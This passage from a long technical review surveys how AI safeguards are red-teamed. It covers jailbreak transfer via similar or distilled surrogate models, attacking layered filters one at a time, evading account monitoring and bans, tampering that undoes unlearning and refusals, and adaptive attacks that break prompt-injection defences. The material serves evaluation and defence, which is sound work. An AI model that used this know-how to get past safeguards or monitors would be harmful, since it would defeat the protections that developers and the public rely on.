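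Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict which text jailbreaks will transfer. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the 10,329 prompts to each of 20 open-weight models ten times. An automatic judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten tries on the source model, and counted it as a success on the target model if its best score there was at least 0.5.

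The similarity measure compared two models on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it took the 100 others with the most similar internal activations in each model, then checked how much the two sets overlapped. This works even when the models have activations of different sizes, and it doesn't involve refusals.

When two models were similar, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. Every very similar pair shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion weights. All 20 models date from 2024 and the largest has 70 billion weights, so the relationship may differ for the leading commercial models of 2026.

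To test whether similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer, rather than something else similar models might share, such as a source of safety data, Angell and colleagues made models more similar on purpose. They trained a student model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. This training involved sending no harmful requests to the target. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the target. New suffixes optimised on the student with Zou and colleagues' method also worked better, although in the pair with the largest student, the suffixes' average score on the target was only about 0.1.

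An attacker could do much the same to a commercial model. Account monitoring that looks for harmful requests would find none until the attacker tried the finished jailbreaks. The attacker would still need access to the target and enough money for tens of thousands of answers.

### Interpreting a failed transfer

When a transferred attack fails, evaluators learn only that this attack from this surrogate didn't work. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, attacks from undefended surrogates almost never fooled the leading defended model, but a direct attack fooled it on about a quarter of the images.

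An attack's failure on the target is more informative if the attack was strong on the surrogate and other attacks are known to transfer between the two models. A jailbreak that works once in ten tries on the surrogate is a poor candidate, so evaluators should report how often each attack worked there. They should also try the attacks on a third model known to be vulnerable. If none work there either, the attacks may be too specific to the surrogate to reveal much about other models. Evaluators should also try each attack several times on the target, because Angell and colleagues would have missed some successes if they had sampled only one response.

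### When is a surrogate worth using?

Developers can usually attack their own models directly, including with gradients, so a surrogate is mainly useful to them as a check on the direct attack, as in the checklist described earlier.

Outside testers have more reason to use a surrogate. They may have no access to a product before its release, or only one chance to try an attack. They can prepare attacks on a surrogate, but they can't confirm that any of them work until they try them on the target. If they can query the target but each query is expensive or risks a ban, they can search on the surrogate and use their queries to test the most promising candidates. Even a candidate that fails may be a good starting point for a search on the target itself, as Suya and colleagues found with image classifiers.

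Evaluators should also test with a surrogate if real attackers would use one, and they should choose it as a competent attacker would. For a defended image classifier, they should use a defended surrogate. For a language model, they should use the most similar open-weight model available, or a student trained on the target's harmless answers. A company that publishes a small model from the same family as its commercial one may already have given attackers a good surrogate. When Angell and colleagues trained students on harmless answers from models in the same family, similarity hardly changed, probably because such models often share training data or have learned from one another. The company can measure how similar its two models are before it publishes the smaller one.

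Even if an attack carries over to the main model, the product's filters may block it. An attacker may therefore need a surrogate for the whole pipeline, which the next section discusses.

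## What is gained by removing safeguards one at a time?

When an input filter blocks a request, testers learn nothing about the layers behind it. The main model might have refused the same request, or it might have answered in full, leaving only the output filter to block the answer. If a red team fails against the whole system, the developer can't tell whether all three safeguards would have stopped the attacks or only one.

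Layers also slow the search. If a system has three independent layers and one guess in 100 gets past each, only one guess in a million gets past all three. A tester who can work on each layer separately needs about 100 guesses per layer, or 300 in total. Similarly, a thief who can feel each of a cheap bicycle lock's three dials click into place needs at most 30 tries instead of 1,000. Working on layers separately helps this much only if the tester can combine the three partial solutions. That is automatic with a lock, but wording that gets past one AI safeguard may stop the wording meant for another from working.

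### Two kinds of access to a layered system

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, describe a tester's access to a layered system along two axes. One is separability, or how far the tester can reach each layer on its own:

- With separable access, the tester can send text straight to the input filter, the main model or the output filter and see what each one does.
- With semi-separable access, every request has to go through the whole system, but the tester can tell which layer stopped it.
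- With inseparable access, the tester sees only that no useful answer came back.

The other axis is how open each layer is, from black-box, where a filter returns only "accept" or "reject", to white-box. A tester can have a lot of one kind of access and little of the other. For example, someone who gets only a yes or no from each layer has no white-box access, but can still work out how to get past the layers one at a time.

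Outsiders often have semi-separable access to commercial systems. When McKenzie and colleagues did their work, the interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which layer had blocked a request, and they could infer the same about OpenAI's GPT-5 from how it behaved. Fully separable access to a product is unlikely, because an attacker who could run the main model alone wouldn't need to get past the filters. But some companies sell their filters as separate services, and an attacker can build a similar pipeline and attack its parts separately. Inseparable access is hard to enforce, since even the time a system takes to refuse can reveal how far the request got.

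McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike, and to run each request through every layer even after one has flagged it. The developer can still tell its own testers which layer flagged the request, and it gets a record of every layer's result without removing any. OpenAI did something similar in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra's tendency to cheat, where the safeguards ran in "observation-only mode". But if the main model refuses, the output filter has only a refusal to check, so evaluators don't learn whether it would have caught a harmful answer. To test the output filter, they need a helpful-only model or a jailbreak that already works on the main model.

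### From 0% to 71%

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much separate access helps. They took Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights, and put one filter before it and another after it. They built six of these pipelines from different filter models, all smaller than Qwen3-14B, and set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. Few products could tolerate that many refusals, so the test favoured the defender.

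ClearHarm, the most harmful test set, consists of weapons requests with no plausible innocent use. An attack succeeded only if an automatic judge gave the answer full marks for being both specific and convincing. PAP, a standard attack that rephrases each request, succeeded on 99% of them with 40 tries per request when the model had no filters. PAP and two other standard attacks succeeded on none of the requests against the best pipeline.

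The researchers then developed an attack layer by layer on the same pipeline, with semi-separable black-box access. It succeeded on 71% of the requests. When they instead developed the part aimed at the filters on their own stand-in pipeline, the attack succeeded on 33%. Computing cost about $1,000 for the first attack and $30 for the second, not counting the considerable cost of earlier trial runs.

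The 71% is the best result from four versions of the attack. Still, when the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and a broader set of requests, the success rate was above 30% in every case. The test behind the 33% slightly favored the attacker. To save time, the researchers chose candidates by trying them on the target's individual filters, which an attacker with inseparable access couldn't do. They expect that such an attacker could choose by testing candidates on the whole pipeline, but they didn't measure how much this would lower the success rate.

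### Attacks can change places when the filters come back

With the filters off, the layered attack did worse than PAP because the parts aimed at the filters distracted the model and made its answers less useful. These filters can only block, so whatever worked on the pipeline also worked on the bare model. The layered attack succeeded on 71% of requests on the pipeline, so it must have succeeded on at least 71% on the bare model. PAP therefore led by at most 28 points on the bare model but trailed by 71 points on the pipeline.

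The ranking of two standard attacks, ReNeLLM and PAP, also reversed between the bare model and the pipelines. On StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 harmful requests, ReNeLLM succeeded on 76% of requests against the bare model and PAP on 65%. PAP did better against all six pipelines, including one where it succeeded on 57% of requests and ReNeLLM on 0%. A red team that kept only the attack that did better on the bare model would have chosen the less successful one for every pipeline. Testers who practise on a weakened version should therefore take several different attacks forward, including some that did only moderately well.

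McKenzie and colleagues also attacked Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 one layer at a time, adapting the method to each, and found jailbreaks for both. The Opus 4 jailbreak worked on 79% of 100 harmful questions about biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI then fixed some of the weaknesses. Anthropic had approved the tests in advance. Without that approval, the researchers say, they would have lost their account because their exploratory searches sent so many harmful requests. An attacker who is banned partway through gains much less from being able to attack the layers separately.

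### Do separate results add up?

A developer who has tested each layer alone may want to work out how well they protect the system together. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past two layers. If both layers judge the same inputs, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1% get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 5.5%.

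Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that testers seldom have the numbers this formula needs. A team that attacks each layer on its own usually ends up with different wording for each. It learns that some wording of a forbidden question gets past each layer, but not whether any single wording gets past both. These results don't show what an attacker could achieve against the assembled system, so Alotaibi and Ahmed measured that separately.

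One study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, attacking it with 100 harmful requests in three independent runs. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. With any one of six safeguards, it succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. The seventh, a separate model that classifies both requests and answers, cut the success rate to 3%.

When the six weak safeguards were tested separately, the attack beat every one of them on 47% of requests, so that was the predicted success rate against all six together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled system, the attack succeeded on 57%. With Llama 2, a more cautious model, the predicted rate was 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%.

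Luck probably explains part of this gap. The search for attacks is random, and two runs against the unprotected Vicuna succeeded on somewhat different requests, with a correlation of 0.62. With that correlation and a 74% success rate for each run, the formula shows that both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore seem to cut the success rate from 74% to 67% when tested separately, because a request counts only if the attacks in both tests succeed. Two of the six safeguards, which read the model's activations, did almost nothing against this attack. The prediction for the pair from the separate tests was 67%, but the measured rate was 75%.

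Separate tests also understated how often the system would refuse harmless requests from ordinary users. Of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, at least one of the seven safeguards refused 60 when tested alone. The assembled system refused those 60 and 23 more. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads instead of just blocking requests, so later safeguards judged different material in the assembled system than they had in separate tests.

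Removing safeguards from the assembled system shows more clearly what each one contributes. With all seven safeguards, the attack succeeded 2% of the time. Removing the classifying model raised that to 57%. With only the classifying model, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, which is too close to 2% to count as a difference. The system refused 26% of the harmless requests with that model alone, compared with 83% with all seven safeguards. The other six made the product far less useful and added no measurable protection against this attack.

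A developer shouldn't remove them on that evidence alone. One of the six, which looks for improbable text, blocked none of the fluent prompts in this attack but blocked every prompt with a meaningless string added to the end. The classifying model was also weaker than it first appeared, because a second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against it 19% of the time. Removing a layer shows only how much it helps against the attacks tested, so developers need to repeat the test with several kinds of attack.

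Evaluators should also include the unprotected model in every comparison. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts, two of them had perfectly correlated failures because neither blocked any prompts. Without the unprotected model as a baseline, that correlation could be mistaken for a serious shared weakness.

### What companies gave government testers

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how they had given access to their systems to AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers AISI's and CAISI's tests of the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers, among other things, AISI's search for universal jailbreaks against the biological-misuse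 safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. That search began in May 2025.

| What testers received | From | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | Both | Find design flaws before release, while they are cheaper to fix |
| Versions with some or all safeguards off | Both | Work on one layer, then put the others back |
| Helpful-only models | Both | See what a full harmful answer looks like, and test output filters on one |
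| Filter scores | Anthropic | Tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt |
| The written reasoning of monitoring models | OpenAI | Learn why a monitor flagged something |
| Internal policies on forbidden content | Both | Know exactly what counts as a success |
| Account bans switched off | OpenAI | Keep working after a monitor has caught them |

Filter scores help most when nearly every attack fails, because a tester without them sees only identical blocks. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem with Claude Opus 4, where their automated search made no progress as long as the filter blocked every attempt. A monitor's written reasoning can help even more than a score, because it may show whether the topic, a particular phrase or the earlier conversation led the monitor to flag the attempt.

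Anthropic gave testers versions of its system ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic says this let them develop attacks on the unprotected version, then refine them against increasingly strong defences. This is a sensible way to search, provided the testers don't discard too many attacks at the first stage. They could also score harmful answers more precisely by comparing them with the full answers from helpful-only models.

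The access led to substantial repairs. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of just blocking that attack. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built custom test versions based on AISI's findings. A later section discusses faults that appeared only in tests of the complete product.

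### Counting flags with the bans switched off

OpenAI cautions that real attackers would lack the private tools and information that AISI had, and could be banned. It says AISI therefore found some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to find.

OpenAI's monitors kept flagging the testers' conversations while bans were turned off. Towards the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak that evaded all the moderation, and it set off many flags in the process. OpenAI concludes that, with this monitoring, it would probably detect and eventually ban anyone developing such an attack. As in the method of Clymer and colleagues, the testers lost no time to bans, and OpenAI could still see when an attacker would have risked one.

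How much the flags would protect the public depends on where attackers develop their attacks. McKenzie and colleagues found gaps in OpenAI's identity checks that let them start new conversations with no link to the flagged ones. An attacker could also practise on a substitute system. The attack that succeeded on 33% of requests needed only 40 queries to the target per request, because its developers did the rest of the work on their own machines. OpenAI's monitors are private and probably hard to imitate, so an attacker might do much worse against them. But the flags measure the risk to attackers who develop their attacks on OpenAI's service, and the most careful attackers have good reason to develop theirs elsewhere.

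The help that testers receive also affects published figures for how long experts take to jailbreak a model. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the AI Security Institute, said that the team took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the difference as 40-fold. Davies attributes the increase more to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and additional training, than to any general improvement in the models. But the protection was narrow. On a single model, requests about biological misuse took around five hours to jailbreak, while other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Davies calls time a rough measure. Testers who see filter scores and aren't banned can also do more in an hour than an ordinary attacker can.

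### Testing before and after safeguards

Much of the access in the table helps testers find jailbreaks. Helpful-only models also let them measure what the model could do for an attacker who had already got past every safeguard. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from both pre-mitigation tests, which measure the dangerous abilities of a model that refuses nothing, and post-mitigation tests, which measure how well the protected version withstands attempts to misuse it.

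The first result matters most if someone steals the weights, removes the safeguards by fine-tuning, or finds a jailbreak that nobody anticipated. The second matters for ordinary access through a website or a paid interface. Bowen and colleagues describe what the four combinations would mean for a release:

| Dangerous abilities before safeguards? | Reliable refusal after? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
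| No | Yes | The developer can probably host the model or publish its weights |
| No | No | Release may still be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Yes | Yes | Hosted access may be acceptable with restrictions; the weights need strong protection |
| Yes | No | The developer should not release the model in any form yet |

If a company published only the second result, readers could not tell the first row from the third, although releasing the weights would be far more dangerous in the third. With only the first result, they could not tell the third row from the fourth.

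In early 2025, few companies published test results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI's report on its o1 model for doing so. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't say how often it refused, and a Meta model described as running "without guardrails" still turned down some requests. Outside evaluators could mostly test only the protected versions. Some have since gained much more access. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

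Both kinds of result can still be too reassuring, even when compared. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testers may fail to draw out everything an unprotected model can do, and that new jailbreaks keep appearing, so each test gives only a lower bound on the possible harm. If McKenzie and colleagues had reported only PAP's success rate, 99% without the filters and 0% with them, their best pipeline would have looked almost perfect. They reached the 71% success rate only with an attack designed for the filters. A company that publishes results with and without its safeguards should therefore also explain how far the testers adapted their attacks to those safeguards.

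An attacker who gets past every safeguard may also get less help than testers measured in the unprotected model, because the jailbreak itself can make the answers worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that their layered attack sometimes made the model's answers less helpful or pulled them off topic. Testers can check for this by asking the protected system the same capability questions through a working jailbreak and comparing the scores.

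## Do attacks on a model's internals predict attacks through its inputs?

Testers who switch off a filter still have to attack the model through its inputs. With a copy of the weights, they can also retrain the model or change its activations while it runs. Ordinary users of a hosted product can't do either, so a successful attack on the internals doesn't prove that the product has a flaw. It may still be evidence about undiscovered input attacks.

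### A larger space that is easier to search

The theoretical case for such tests is that a model may behave well on every input tested and still behave terribly on a rare one. Suppose testers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the model then passes m random tests. The chance of at least one failure in the next n similar uses is n / (m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses would be 99.9%.

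A deliberate search can miss the bad input too. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, discusses Paul Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't write the input. Christiano proposed relaxing the testers' task so that they only have to describe such an input and work out how the model would respond.

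Testers can apply a similar idea by setting a model's activations directly. Suppose the early layers turn an input x into activations g(x), and the later layers turn activations a into an answer h(a). Testers can search for activations that lead to a bad answer within a set R that contains everything g can produce. If no activations in R lead to a bad answer, no input does either. Activations are continuous, so gradients guide this search much better than they guide a search over tokens. Failing to find a bad answer doesn't prove that there isn't one, unless the testers can show that the search covered all of R.

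But a failure found by attacking the internals may be a false alarm. For example, a toy network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute two activations, a = x and b = −x, and misbehave if a + b exceeds a threshold. The sum is 0 for every real input, but testers who vary a and b separately between −1 and 1 can raise it as high as 2. If the threshold is 3, they can prove the network is safe without trying any inputs. If it is 1, they will find a failure at a = b = 1, which no input can cause.

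The set R therefore has to be large enough to make failures easy to find, but small enough that a good model can pass. Allowing complete control over a language model's last layer would make R far too large, because a tester could use that control to write any answer. Hubinger suggests weighting each described situation by the probability that the model will encounter it. This would give a = b = 1 no weight, but estimating such probabilities for a language model's activations is much harder.

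Fine-tuning fits the argument less well because it changes h. The retrained model may give answers that the original wouldn't give for any activations, and a training run that fails to produce bad behaviour doesn't rule out an input that would. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether tampering with weights reveals anything about input attacks.

### Sixty-five models that should have forgotten

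Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied this question using unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. It answered 70% of questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could be misused, compared with 25% for random guessing. They applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions from each at different stages of training. They also included one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

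The researchers tried five input attacks on each model. Two used gradients, one searched for text to which the model assigned high probability, one used another language model to write and improve the wording, and one was a handwritten prompt. They also tried six kinds of tampering. Two perturbed the activations, one at the embeddings and one at a later layer. One deleted some of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. Each attack had to use the same change for every question, because otherwise an attacker with enough control could force the right answer to each one, regardless of what knowledge the model contained.

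The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the version from each method that best combined forgetting with keeping other abilities.

| Method | What the unlearning does | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Trains the model to predict hazardous text badly | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
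| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an attacker pushes on the activations | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous text | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |
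| PB&J | Blocks activations that hazardous answers depend on | 31% | 32% | 64% |

In tests that used only prompts, RR, the circuit-breaker defence mentioned earlier, appeared to have erased almost all of the knowledge, but tampering brought nearly all of it back. Only TAR withstood the tampering, but the TAR model could barely write fluently, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

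For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. That step used biology papers without the hazardous material, so it can hardly have taught the model the answers, which must already have been in the model. Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although their appendix lists some runs of 25 or 50 steps.

Tampering also took little compute. By the researchers' count, each gradient-guided text attack ran the model at least 2,560 times, while no fine-tuning attack took more than 50 steps.

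### Ranking models and setting a ceiling

A tampering test could help evaluators predict input attacks by showing which models are more vulnerable to them, or by giving an upper limit on how successful the attacks could be. In these experiments, different kinds of tampering provided these two types of information.

Gentler tampering attacks better predicted how the models ranked against prompts. Perturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text tended to recover the most knowledge from the models that were also weakest against prompts. Fine-tuning on biology papers followed a different pattern from all the other attacks. Among the eight versions in the table, RMU was the second most vulnerable to prompts but the second least vulnerable to tampering.

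Fine-tuning on biology papers was better as an upper bound on the success of input attacks. The stronger of the two attacks of this kind did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then tried a private input attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat it on 60 models. Among the attacks on model internals, only weight deletion and fine-tuning on unrelated text still clearly correlated with the success of AISI's attack.

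These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the 65 models are successive stages of the same eight training runs. The five exceptions also show that a better input attack can exceed the ceiling. Even when the ceiling holds, it can be very loose. For RR it was 66%, while the best prompt reached only 28%, so a developer would learn little from it about what an undiscovered prompt could do.

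Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results improve predictions when an evaluator already has results from some input attacks. They fitted a formula to predict the success of the best input attack, then tested it on unlearning methods it hadn't been fitted to. When the formula used results from four attacks, its fit was 0.83 if these included tampering attacks and 0.77 if they didn't, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Including tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks.

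They think this understates the value of tampering, because their two strongest input attacks were so similar that one largely predicted the other, and a future attack may resemble neither. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that tampering would predict such an attack any better. Most tampering results on the first biology test predicted little about a second biology test, also from AISI.

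### Do the findings extend to refusals and filters?

Attacks on a model's internals may predict attacks through its inputs especially well in the case of unlearning. If a model has really lost some knowledge, neither a prompt nor a brief fine-tuning run can bring it back, so both kinds of attack test whether the knowledge is gone. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in place, and fine-tuning might remove refusals just as easily from a model that resists clever prompts as from one that doesn't.

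Che and colleagues repeated their experiment with nine variants of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. On those eight, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. But they found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked and how well input attacks worked. With so few models, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

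The experiments on refusals also included Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its requests over several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's, but tampering usually didn't do better. Tampering success was therefore not an upper bound on the success of the strongest prompt-based attack on refusals, although it had been an upper bound in the unlearning experiments.

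A larger study suggests why fine-tuning might be a poor guide to how easily a model can be jailbroken. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. After malicious tampering, every model with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence averaged between 0.82 and 0.85. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before any tampering. These models had very different safeguards but ended up within 0.03 of each other, so their scores after tampering are little help in judging which is easier to jailbreak. The study didn't compare tampering with input attacks, so it doesn't directly test the predictions of Che and colleagues.

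Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost at most 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, tampering that maximised the harmfulness score cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%. An evaluator who looked only at harmfulness would have judged this badly damaged model dangerous.

Neither study included filters. Fine-tuning the main model leaves a separate filter unchanged, so it doesn't show which inputs get past the filter. A filter that reads the model's activations is harder to assess by fine-tuning, which may change them. Testers could instead perturb the filter's embeddings, which would be a relaxed search in Christiano's sense. They would still need to find real text with the same effect.

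### Does resisting one kind of tampering protect against other attacks?

In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argues that developers of both open and closed models should work on tamper resistance as a step towards wider robustness. This makes sense for unlearning, because if retraining a model doesn't restore the removed knowledge, a prompt is unlikely to elicit much of it.

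Whether attacks on internals predict attacks through inputs is less clear for defences designed against one kind of tampering. TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, aim to resist fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found them vulnerable to simple attacks. It points out that nobody had tested them against two well-known attacks that need no training: suppressing the activations that accompany refusal, and starting the model's answer for it. In terms of the earlier argument, their designers had searched a large space that didn't contain everything an attacker could do.

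Hossain and colleagues found no defence that resisted all their attacks and kept the model useful. A published version of TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the general test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. One defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 with carefully chosen settings. Against the same attack at full strength, no defence in that comparison brought the score below 0.82.

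### When anyone can alter the model

For models with downloadable weights, a tampering test directly measures a real threat, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, and the developer can't ban them or patch their copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may still lose its safeguards to an attack that takes only minutes and costs tens of dollars. Most developers of leading open-weight models report no tampering tests. The paper names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only such model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2025, so that count may be out of date.

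*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a capable attacker. This attacker has technical experts and millions of dollars of computing time, but can't build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

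Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one biology test, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version outperformed human experts. The usual pre-release check, which counts refusals, would have shown no cause for concern. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. The cybersecurity version did worse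 than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI's researchers didn't retrain the rival open models the way they retrained gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But the absolute scores for gpt-oss may underestimate what an attacker could eventually do with it, because the researchers used the methods of 2025, and an attacker who keeps a copy of the weights can try again with better ones.

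### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard measure of what an attacker gains by removing a model's safeguards. It multiplies the model's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests the model complies with, and calls the product "effective dangerous capability". The safety gap is the increase in this product after the safeguards are removed. For example, a model that answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10% of dangerous requests would score 0.07. If removing its safeguards lowered accuracy to 65% and raised compliance to 95%, the score would rise to about 0.62, a gap of about 0.55.

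In tests of Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, the gap was wider for larger models in both families. The Llama results on biology show that this happened because larger models knew more, so removing their refusals made a larger amount of dangerous knowledge available. A developer who tests a small model and finds little danger therefore can't assume the same of a larger one in the same family.

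The measure is rough. It uses harmless multiple-choice questions to test knowledge, because publishing dangerous questions with expert answers could help attackers. A model that complies with everything and guesses at random would score 0.25 while offering no real help. Multiplying average compliance by average knowledge also assumes that the two are unrelated, but a model might comply mostly with the requests it answers badly. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that the toolkit includes only two ways of removing safeguards and that its small datasets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous abilities.

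A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe either. A knowledgeable model that never refused requests has almost no gap, because removing its safeguards changes little. This is another reason to publish the scores from before and after removal, as Bowen and colleagues recommend, and not just the difference.

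## How much do access choices change measured robustness?

A red team with more access to a system often also has more time and more skill. If it succeeds where an earlier team failed, the access may not be the reason. To measure the effect of access, researchers have to keep the defence and the attackers' effort the same and change only what the attackers know or can see. Few published comparisons do this throughout, but several do it for some of their tests.

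### Twelve defences, attacked again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which reports their attacks on twelve existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Designers usually test such defences with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search program given little computing power. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

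The researchers considered three kinds of attacker: those with white-box access to the model, those who see its text and its scores for every possible token, and those who see only its text. They assumed all three had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, however much computation it took.

They searched for attacks in four ways:

- The researchers used gradient search, which they consider unreliable on text, against only one defence.
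- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights towards whatever scored well.
- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
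- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in a prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the model's processing when it starts to produce something harmful | 100% |
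| StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out text that looks like an attack | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a second model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs an AI agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

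The tests differed between defences, so the table is not a ranking. For Data Sentinel, the figure is how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

A weak attack can also hide differences between defences. AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office tasks, comes with a fixed prompt injection. On the 80 cases the researchers chose, this injection never worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no defence or with any of seven defences. The evolutionary search succeeded on 75% of the cases with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. These two defences may therefore have helped this model somewhat, which the fixed injection could not have shown. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%. But the researchers see no benefit in defences like Spotlighting, and each search ran only once, so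 the difference needs confirming.

### What the attackers knew and how hard they tried

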